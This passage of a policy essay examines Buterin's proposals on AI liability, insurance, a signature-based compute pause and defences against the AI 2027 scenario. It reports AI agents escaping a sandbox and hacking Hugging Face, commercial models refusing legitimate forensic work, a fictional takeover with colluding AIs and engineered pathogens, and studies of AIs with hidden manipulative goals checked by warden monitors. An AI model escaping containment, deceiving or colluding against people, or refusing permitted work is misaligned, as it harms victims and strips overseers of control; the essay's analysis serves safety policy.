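If a shipping company's AI agent disables a rival's computers, the rival could sue the shipping company, the cloud service that supplied the agent, or the developer that trained the model. Buterin would start with the user, who decides exactly what the AI does. A user who has to pay for accidents will want a tool that keeps responding to instructions, which Buterin compares to a "mecha suit" for the mind, rather than a system that acts alone. User liability also avoids the side effects of making developers pay for everything their customers do, which gives developers a reason to keep their models secret, monitor customers and shut out whole countries.

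But some users are anonymous or have no money. Buterin replies that the average customer can pay, so developers would still compete to sell products that don't get customers sued. He accepts that user liability isn't enough when the harm could be catastrophic, and that someone with more resources also needs a reason to be careful. The obvious candidates are deployers (firms that offer AI as a service) and developers. Holding them responsible is harder for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed.

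Lawmakers have not moved far in this direction. California's later law, S.B. 53, requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law doesn't focus on liability and caps financial penalties at $1 million. The European Commission dropped its AI Liability Directive, and the European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press.

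All three kinds of liability also require somebody to sue. Lopez (2026), in *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, warns that corporate liability doesn't cover AI agents with no owner. An agent might copy itself to other people's servers and keep running after its developer had gone out of business, though the servers would still have owners.

### The owner of the hijacked machine

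Buterin's most distinctive suggestion is to make whoever owns or operates equipment liable for damages if an AI system takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. For example, if an AI hacked a company's DNA-making machines and produced a virus with them, the company could owe money to the people who fell ill.

Omohundro had called for secure infrastructure without settling who would pay for it, and Peterson, Miller and Duettmann had doubted that firms would accept even a small extra cost. Buterin's liability rule gives the owner a reason to accept it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that an AI hijacks a company's machines and does $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so security that removes the risk is worth up to that much a year. Without liability, the company would count only its own losses from a break-in. If it had to pay for all the damage,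 and could afford to, spending up to $5 million a year would also be in its own interest.

A company with $50 million in assets can't lose more than $50 million, however much harm it causes. If it has a 1% chance each year of an accident that would wipe out those assets, its expected loss is $0.5 million a year, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that a company whose assets are smaller than the harm it could cause takes too little care, and may also enter a business it should stay out of, because other people bear most of the risk. The paper's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

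The size of the gap depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, the company pays whenever its equipment causes the harm, while under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. The table applies both rules to a security programme that costs $0.4 million a year and cuts the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%.

| Who decides, and under which rule | Yearly benefit to the decider | Worth buying? |
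|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Company with $500 million, strict liability | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Company with $50 million, strict liability | $0.25 million | No |
| Company with $50 million, negligence | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Company with $50 million, full insurance priced by risk | $2.5 million | Yes |
| Company with $50 million, full insurance at a flat price | $0 | No |

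Negligence works better than strict liability for the smaller company, unless courts set the standard too high. If they required a $2 million programme, the company would do better to ignore the requirement and risk the $50 million. Courts would also have to decide what counts as adequate security against AI systems whose abilities change every few months. Buterin doesn't choose between negligence and strict liability.

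Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes an opposite effect. Safety is slightly cheaper for a company that an accident could bankrupt, because in a bankruptcy it would have lost the money it spent on safety anyway. The effect is tiny for rare catastrophes. At a 1% risk, a dollar of security costs the company about 99 cents.

Equipment-owner liability has other problems that more money wouldn't solve. An attacker who can't get into one company's servers may use another's. The first company then escapes liability, but the catastrophe still happens, so some of its security spending only moves the attack. The rule could also ruin people who have little control over their equipment. If an AI ran an attack through 10,000 home routers and a court divided $1 billion of damages equally, each household would owe $100,000 for a device whose software it can't inspect. It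 would be sensible to exempt households and perhaps hold the manufacturer liable instead. Buterin warns against putting liability everywhere, because small innovators need some freedom from lawsuits.

### Making firms insure

Insurance could close the gap between what a company owes and what it can pay, but the companies that most need it have little reason to buy it. At a fair price, $500 million of cover against a 1% annual risk costs $5 million a year. For the company with $50 million, nine-tenths of that premium would cover losses it would never have paid. Shavell's analysis implies that the company may rationally go without insurance, which is why many proposals make it compulsory. A government could instead restrict a risky activity to firms with enough assets, which Shavell (2005) also considers. This is reasonable for nuclear plants but less so for servers, since most hospitals and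 universities need them and few have $500 million to spare.

Compulsory insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can see how careful they are and charge accordingly. Shavell notes that insurers can easily check whether a factory has installed a safety device, but may be unable to tell how well the factory trains its operators. In computer security, an insurer can check that employees need a physical key to log in more easily than it can check that somebody reads the security alerts on weekends. If the insurer charges every firm the same, victims still get paid, but firms lose their reason to be careful and the risk may rise.

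Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, finds strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms take less care when they can't pay for the damage. He cites Judson Boomhower's work on drilling as evidence that compulsory insurance can reduce this problem. Insurance has a mixed record in computer security. Tech Policy Press credits nervous insurers in the 2010s with helping to make multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, standard. But critics whom Trout cites have found insurers charging too little to win customers, rewarding superficial compliance and encouraging firms to hide information.

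Insurers were also moving away from AI risks in 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. If a government made this insurance compulsory, there might be nobody willing to sell it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) considers the government as the insurer of last resort, though it notes that not even governments could pay for an existential catastrophe.

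Buterin's rule covers catastrophes, where damages are least likely to be affordable. An essay in Noema magazine describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company responsible, which would then have no financial reason to care whether the system might kill a million more. The essay recommends punitive damages, or payments beyond the harm done. In one version, courts would impose them after smaller accidents that resemble the feared catastrophe, while the company can still pay. Courts could also impose them on equipment owners, for instance if an AI hijacked a DNA-making machine but produced nothing dangerous.

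Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, recommends the approach that governments took to nuclear power. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them. The liability would be exclusive, meaning that nobody else would be liable. This makes it clear who must buy insurance, and victims don't have to find out which firm was careless. But the owner of a badly protected server would have no legal reason to protect it better, and Buterin wants to give owners that reason. Exclusive liability may make developers more careful than Buterin's rule would, but his rule is better at hardening the systems that a careless developer's AI might attack.

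### Whether Hugging Face should pay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, software made by JFrog. JFrog had not known about the flaw and has since fixed it.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents then got in through weaknesses in how the company processed datasets, obtained passwords and similar credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had altered its public models and datasets. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach an employee within minutes on any day of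 the week.

Its investigators first tried commercial AI models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours instead of days. This modestly supports Buterin's preference for defensive tools that no single company controls, though attackers can also download open-weight models.

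Two lawsuits followed in California. On 29 September a public interest group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI. The group claims that OpenAI had disabled safeguards against hacking and given its agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It also accuses OpenAI of making others bear the costs of its unsafe decisions, and alludes to a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence a priority. On this view, a call for everyone to harden their computers can let an AI company pass its costs on to others. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

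California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that the company knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards, which makes it a "public nuisance" under state law. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky models. An OpenAI spokesman replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, and that the company had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

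Neither suit tests Buterin's rule, since both are against the developer. The rule wouldn't have applied anyway, because the break-in was not a catastrophe. But suppose the agents had used Hugging Face's servers to shut down a chain of hospitals and done $500 million of damage. OpenAI could not escape by arguing that its AI had acted by itself, because the California Legislature's *Civil Code section 1714.46* rules out that defence. It could still present evidence that someone else was partly to blame. A court might therefore consider Hugging Face's security even without a special rule for equipment owners. (Anthropic regards liability for autonomous AI as an open legal question, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.)

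There is a decent case for making Hugging Face pay something, because it accepts files from strangers and so has to expect malicious ones, and nobody else could have fixed its systems. But a quick repair after an attack doesn't prove the company was careless beforehand. JFrog's flaw is a harder case. Buterin's rule covers owners and operators, who can't patch a flaw they don't know about. The company that wrote the software might have found it, but the rule doesn't mention software makers.

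Sharing the damages could also make OpenAI less careful. If similar accidents cause $5 million of expected damage a year and courts charge 20% of it to the hacked companies, OpenAI's share is $4 million. It would then have no financial reason to buy a $4.5 million safeguard that prevents all of them, even though the safeguard costs less than the damage. A court could avoid this by charging OpenAI in full and fining the hacked company separately if it had neglected a well-known precaution. Under this rule, Hugging Face should probably pay little or nothing, because its weaknesses are public but no evidence has been published that it neglected such a precaution.

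Blaming the victim has other drawbacks. Hugging Face published its account of the breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A company that expected lawsuits might have kept quiet, leaving other companies less time to look for the same weaknesses. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* that talk of "rogue" agents distracts investigators from the decisions of OpenAI's managers. A long argument about Hugging Face's security could also distract investigators from those decisions.

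### Three signatures a week

Liability can't restrain a military, and it works slowly. If Buterin were convinced the world needed something stronger than liability, he would want the ability to cut available computing power worldwide by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical time. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Buterin's preferred method is to put a trusted chip in all new industrial AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three digital signatures every week, each from a different international body, at least one of them without military ties. Any of the three could stop the hardware by refusing to sign. Buterin would exempt consumer devices.

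The scheme is a form of central control, since it gives three bodies power over much of the world's computing. Buterin replies that this power is all or nothing, because the same signatures work on every machine and the signers have no practical way to authorise one without the rest. A government that wanted to stop a rival's AI would therefore have to stop its own. He prefers this to the plan of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the United States to win a decisive lead and then force China to accept limits.

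This is a good answer to the fear of favouritism. The signers would also have much less power than the officials who watch Bostrom's "freedom tags", since they couldn't read anyone's messages or single anyone out. But any one of them could threaten to stop the world's data centres unless it got what it wanted. A shutdown could also happen by accident. If each body has a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in a given week, the chance of an unplanned shutdown in a year is about 14%. Accepting any two signatures would nearly eliminate such accidents, but then no single body could order a pause. Signatures that lasted a month would give a body time to correct a mistake, but would delay a pause in an emergency.

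A pause would hurt defenders too. Hugging Face's investigators needed AI on their own machines, and a pause might shut those machines down while the attacker kept running on hijacked laptops. Buterin thinks cutting a runaway AI's computing power by a factor of ten to a hundred could make it lose a fast contest it would otherwise win. This is plausible if the AI depends on data centres more than its opponents do.

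The scheme also takes time to prepare, and lack of time was the critics' complaint. If the world's computing power doubles every year and old chips stay in use, chips with the new part will make up half of the total after one year, 75% after two, 90% after a little more than three, and 99% after nearly seven. Governments that expect superintelligence in five years would have to start within two years to reach even 90%.

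Buterin also mentions simpler measures, such as registering hardware and verifying its location. To check a chip's location, a server can send it a challenge and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond shows that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location checks for advanced chips that American companies export. Such checks can reveal smuggling, but they can't stop a chip or show what it is computing. They also treat countries differently, whereas Buterin wants equal limits for everyone.

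It would be difficult to exempt a particular user from Buterin's hardware pause, but a country that makes its own chips could leave the trusted component out of the chips it makes for its army. Buterin suggests random inspections, which would have to include military data centres. He admits that both liability and the pause have gaps and are only temporary measures, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in about five years.

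### Paying for defences that anyone can use

Liability gives a hospital a reason to buy secure software, but it doesn't fund software that every hospital may copy. In a post published by the Institute for Law & AI, a strong supporter of AI liability concedes that liability alone can't solve this kind of problem. If a free, secure operating system would save each of 1,000 hospitals $50,000 a year, it would be worth $50 million a year to them together, but no single hospital would pay $10 million a year to maintain it.

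Insurers could pay for some of this work. Trout points out that car insurers set up a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. A few large insurers could agree to share the cost much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could.

Buterin thinks d/acc needs public funding more than most programmes do because it tries to avoid central points of control, which businesses often charge for. He is mindful of the common criticisms that governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed planning and that donors tend to support whatever sounds good or whoever has the right friends.

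His earlier answer to the first criticism was quadratic funding, in which many small donations attract more matching money than one large donation. In its basic form, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, including $9,900 from the matching fund, while a single $100 donation gets no match. No official chooses the winners, but a person who could pose as 100 donors would turn $100 into $10,000, so the system needs reliable proof that each donor is a different person. Buterin accepts that the system also became a popularity contest. Projects had to campaign for donations, and the obscure software that everything else depended on got nothing.

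Another method, used by the Ethereum-based network Optimism, has a small group of experts reward projects after they have proved useful. This reduces the need to campaign but makes friendship with the experts more valuable. Deep funding, his latest attempt, is supposed to avoid both problems. He doesn't think a method has to be perfect, since markets aren't, but it should let developers of good open projects make a living without unacceptable compromises.

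In 2025 the leading vaccines, brain-computer interfaces and hardware were nearly all proprietary. Buterin thinks the public trusts them less as a result, because outsiders can't check how they work. He also thinks it encourages companies and countries to focus on beating each other rather than on having defences ready before superintelligent AI arrives.

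## The dispute over AI 2027: would defences against disease and persuasion hold?

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and several colleagues published AI 2027, a detailed story about how superhuman AI might arrive. It has two endings, and in the worse one an AI system kills nearly everybody with engineered diseases in 2030. Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that by 2030 people could have defences that would make such an easy victory for the AI unlikely.

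He asks whether an AI system that wanted to kill everyone could do it quickly and at little risk to itself, so his reply is about how much hardening can do after alignment has failed. He doesn't try to settle whether superhuman AI would be dangerous by default or how soon it will arrive, though he expects it later than 2027.

### From a committee vote to an epidemic

In the story, an American company called OpenBrain leads the field. In 2027 its safety researchers find signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who talk to it for hours every day.

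In 2028 Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI secretly agree to support each other against people. They encourage an arms race and then arrange a peace, under which both countries hand control to Consensus-1, a system the two AIs designed together. Its official purpose is to help everyone flourish, but it actually serves the two AIs. By then most diseases have cures, robots run a fast-growing economy of their own, and everybody knows people would lose a war against the machines.

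In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way of its factories. It releases a dozen quietly spreading pathogens in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the few survivors, such as people in bunkers.

Buterin's main objection is that the attacker's powers grow enormously in AI 2027 while everyone else's stay roughly where they were. Yet AI 2027's own chart includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and even mind uploading. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors. A lot depends on who controls the second-strongest AI, and most of the later argument was about that.

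### Eighteen times less transmission

Buterin's biological estimate is about how many people each infected person infects. If the average is above one, an outbreak grows, and if it is below one, the outbreak dies out. He suggests three measures that could lower it:

- Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light clean the air, which cuts transmission by a factor of 4.
- Automatic tests tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can stay away from others. This cuts it by a factor of 3.
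- Treatments strengthen the immune defences of the nose and lungs, which cuts it by a factor of 1.5.

Together they cut transmission by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A disease like measles, in which each case causes about 15 more when nobody is immune, would drop to 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.8, new cases per case and die out. Buterin puts the combined effect at perhaps 10 to 20 times and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. For measles, that is true only towards the top of his range, because at a factor of 10 each case would still cause 1.5 more.

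The estimate also assumes that everybody adopts all three measures. Suppose a measure cuts transmission by a factor f but reaches only a share c of the contacts between people. The fraction of transmission that remains is then

1 − c + c ÷ f.

If cleaner air reaches half of all contacts, 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.625 of the transmission remains, so transmission falls by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The factor for testing drops from 3 to 1.5, and the factor for immunity from 1.5 to 1.2. Multiplied together, the three factors come to 2.9, and each case of the measles-like disease still causes about 5 new ones. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of adoption and for a milder disease, roughly as contagious as a pandemic flu.

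| Share of contacts each measure reaches | Combined factor | New cases per case, starting from 15 | New cases per case, starting from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 97% | 15.3 | 0.98 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 0.83 | 0.1 |

Half-finished defences would stop the flu-like disease, but the measles-like one would die out only if each measure reached about 97% of contacts. These results come from a simple averaging model, which treats all contacts as equally risky and assumes that contacts with clean air are no more likely than others to have testing. If the same half of contacts got all three measures, because only rich cities bought them, each case of the measles-like disease would cause about 8 new ones.

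An attack would still do harm even with full adoption. If each case causes 0.83 new cases on average, each initial infection leads to about six cases, including itself. If Consensus-1 used its drones to infect ten million people directly, about 60 million would catch the disease. Buterin's measures limit how far a pathogen spreads from person to person, which matters less if the attacker can deliver it to everyone.

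Buterin's point about detection may be more important than the multiplication. Consensus-1's plan works only if almost everybody carries the pathogens before anyone notices. Standard PCR tests would miss a new virus because they detect only known genetic sequences, so Buterin proposes devices that continually sequence whatever is in the environment. Enough of these devices would detect a quiet epidemic early, even if the attacker used several agents that were dangerous only in combination, though people would still have to act on the warning.

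He admits his list doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that existing life uses). He doubts either could produce the sudden, clean victory in the story, and thinks it is clearer how to defend against them on equal terms.

### Lamps in care homes and novices in a laboratory

Trials don't yet support a fourfold cut from cleaner air. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* reports a randomised trial of ultraviolet appliances in the common spaces of homes for older adults, which recorded 596 infections. The main comparison found no significant difference in the infection rate. A second analysis, which modelled all the study's cycles together, found 12.2% fewer infections with the appliances.

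If transmission fell by the same proportion, it fell by a factor of 1.14. But residents also breathe in their bedrooms, which had no appliances. In the averaging model, lamps that reached only 16% of contacts would reduce overall transmission by 12% if they cut it by a factor of four in those contacts. The trial therefore can't show whether the lamps were too weak or were in too few rooms.

Far-UVC is a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates skin, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, the protocol for a trial in care homes, reports that far-UVC kills viruses well in the laboratory but that its benefit to patients "remains unproven". The researchers are comparing far-UVC lamps with identical-looking ones that give off only visible light, and plan to count infections over three years.

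Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, describe a six-month trial in 12 Danish homes with 635 residents. Ten homes carried on as usual, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had lamps in both its common rooms and residents' rooms. The homes were not assigned at random, and because each treated group had only one home, one bad outbreak could decide the result. The team ran the trial partly to judge whether a randomised trial was worth running.

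Filters and ventilation work differently from lamps and may do better, so these trials don't refute the factor of four. For now that figure is a target for engineers, and a government that relied on it would be taking a large risk.

There is also some evidence about how much AI helps attackers. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

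So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis estimated the benefit on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with AI did better than novices who had only the internet, and sometimes better than experts. The review reports that the novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

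In mid-2025, then, amateurs' lack of practical skill still gave some protection. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, so newer ones may help more. Consensus-1 has robots, so it wouldn't need a novice to do the lab work. According to the same review, AI agents already outperform the median expert on laboratory-automation tasks, so this protection is probably temporary. Clean air would help against both amateurs and an AI with robots.

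### Three conditions

Buterin says his countermeasures could save more than a small community of hobbyists only under three conditions. Local authorities, human or AI, must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Consensus-1 must also be unable to hack everyone's defences at once. Finally, it must not control public information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

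He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments buy everything from one supplier or use local and open-source technology. On the second, he expects defenders to have the advantage in computer security eventually. He thinks pessimists give up too easily on the third. He proposes a more fragmented internet, so that no single platform reaches everybody, and a personal AI that runs on its owner's device, is loyal to the owner, and warns of manipulation.

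A modest version already exists in Taiwan, where an app called Message Checker scans messages on the user's own phone. Such apps can check links, cryptocurrency addresses and rumours. Buterin wants later versions to help people resist a superhuman persuader by giving them an AI that is only slightly less capable than the persuader. He accepts that it would be very hard to get everyone to use one in time, but if the crucial decisions all fall within one election cycle, it may be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make them.

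### How persuasive AI is

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and how much further AI moved it.

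| Human persuaders | Points moved by the humans | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and prepared for them, and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, people decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI by about 21 pence.

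The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could barely tell when a partner had made things up.

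These results show the danger, but they also support Buterin's case. An unlimited AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, far more than anybody could look up while chatting, but a personal AI could check them as fast as they arrived. A chat service could also slow its AI down. The AI's effect faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up five to ten months later, though an AI that talks to people every day could repeat itself.

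All of these people had agreed to take part in a study and talk about a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary chatbot use. They built a chatbot with the usual features and recruited 3,160 American voters, who first used it for four weeks without any persuasion. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used the normal chatbot, and a third used the normal chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

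Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the shifts would have been about 1 and 21 percentage points.

One reason is that the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and never to 40% of the group, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The mentions were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open version. Still, users rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

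It's unclear how far this applies to Agent-5, which wouldn't have to wait for an opening because officials in the story ask it directly about policy for hours a day. Velez and colleagues found no sign that people with more openings changed their minds more, but even the third of participants with the most openings averaged fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks. Nobody has tested the effect of talking for hours a day with an adviser that is usually right.

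Agent-5 may not need to be extraordinarily persuasive. AI 2027 deliberately avoids claiming that a superintelligent AI could talk anybody into anything. It says its story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist, because important people already want to believe that it is safe. A personal AI that catches false claims would do little against an adviser whose individual claims are nearly all true.

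### A test of the personal AI

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested something close to Buterin's personal AI. They asked 120 people to make decisions with an AI's help, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In some conversations the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high broker's fee. Half the participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warden could not block anything or see the first AI's private reasoning.

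The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. This is encouraging for Buterin, because his analyser would also be the weaker side. The warden helped least in the hiring task, where the reduction was not statistically significant.

The warden also gave false alarms. When the AI was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often. If 10 conversations in 1,000 were manipulative, a warden would prevent between three and four bad decisions and cause about 85 in the other 990. If all mistakes were equally harmful, it would be worth having only where at least one conversation in five was manipulative. But some of the mistakes it caused were harmless, such as offering an AI a single file instead of a whole folder. A minister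 deciding whether to give an AI control of the army can also tolerate many false alarms, though somebody planning a holiday would probably switch the warden off.

A simple warning may achieve part of the effect at almost no cost. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that an AI might have instructions to persuade them, and this warning made them harder to persuade.

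The test doesn't show how a warden would fare against a superintelligent manipulator that had studied it. The testers also chose the warden's instructions and could be fairly confident that it would try to follow them. Kokotajlo doesn't think the people in his story could count on that.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answered the essay point by point on the forum LessWrong. In the scenario's bad ending, nobody has worked out how to make an AI loyal to anyone, though OpenBrain thinks it has. DeepCent's AI, the second strongest, is in league with OpenBrain's, and he imagines that the two have bought up, partnered with or crushed their competitors. AI systems that want people to lose have therefore designed nearly all of the wonderful technologies of 2029.

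Another commenter, Abram Demski, argued that if a filter or vaccine threatened the takeover, the AI systems could fail to invent it or supply a poor version. He doubted that hundreds of AI companies would solve this, because they would all train their models with similar methods on similar data.

This is a good answer to Buterin's charge of inconsistency, because everyone's technology does improve in the story but people don't control it. The answer is less convincing for defences that are simple enough to test. People can design an air filter without a superintelligent AI and install it before any AI is in a position to sabotage it. A cheap particle counter shows whether the filter works, whoever made it. An AI-designed vaccine is harder to check, and a personal AI adviser is harder still, since a disloyal one could behave perfectly until it mattered.

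Tom Davidson, a researcher who partly defended Buterin in the discussion, thought sabotage might also expose an AI. OpenBrain's staff could ask it for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be suspicious, and the staff could train it not to hold back.

Kokotajlo replied that AI companies already neglect good ideas for preventing concentrations of power, and few people conclude that the companies are evil. An AI could fund impressive defensive projects and leave out only those that would stop it. Lukas Finnveden objected that pressure from all of OpenBrain would have more effect than pressure from a few outsiders. Kokotajlo agreed that it would be different if the entire company distrusted its AI, but he expected only a few junior employees to do so. Davidson's test is worth running, but it requires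 managers willing to act on an ambiguous result, and in the story they have already ignored one.

Rival AI systems would help only if some of them sided with people. Finnveden thought several hostile AI systems would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson asked why one of them wouldn't inform on the others for a reward, which people could promise through courts and contracts. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, answered that people could neither verify nor enforce a deal with something so much smarter. Finnveden favoured offering such deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would offer enough, even if a large enough offer would save them.

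The assumption of a single dominant American company has weakened since then. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a scenario from the same team, gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each one month behind. The team says it did this because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. This makes Buterin's first condition more plausible, but it doesn't show that any competitor's AI would be trustworthy. Kokotajlo had said in 2025 that he would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. He also thought that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so the safe company would fall behind.

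### Six months behind

Even trustworthy defenders might be too slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He wrote that if defensive AI reliably stays ahead, somebody should have built it before the problem appeared. The wardens of 2026 are a partial answer, but they are only a research prototype and were developed after manipulative AI systems had appeared.

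A commenter called Viliam guessed that fewer than 1% of people would prepare for an attack, and suggested that an AI could make preparing look ridiculous. If 1% of people adopted Buterin's three measures, each person with a measles-like disease would infect an average of about 14.7 others instead of 15.

Buterin concedes that many of his measures are unrealistic on a short timeline in the world of 2025, but he relies on AI to speed up construction for defenders as well as attackers. Davidson supports him, arguing that an AI takeover also requires factories and machines that take years to build, so a defender six months behind should be all right. Kokotajlo fears that six months would be too far behind.

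The numbers in AI 2027 show why Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree. The story's robot economy doubles about once a year, so a rival six months behind would have about 71% as many robots, which is enough to install a lot of filters. But the copies of Agent-5 do a century's worth of thinking in the first half of 2028, so a rival six months behind in research might not recognise the weapon in time to build a defence against it. Davidson is probably right about defences that work against many weapons, and Kokotajlo about those that must match a particular one.

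Buterin himself told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that, in the worst case, whoever first made a sudden leap, such as advanced nanotechnology or a hundredfold increase in computing power, might find all the other improvements before anyone else and take over. His argument against AI 2027 assumes that progress will be smooth enough for others to keep up. It is also stronger the later superhuman AI arrives, as Kokotajlo agreed.

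### One way in

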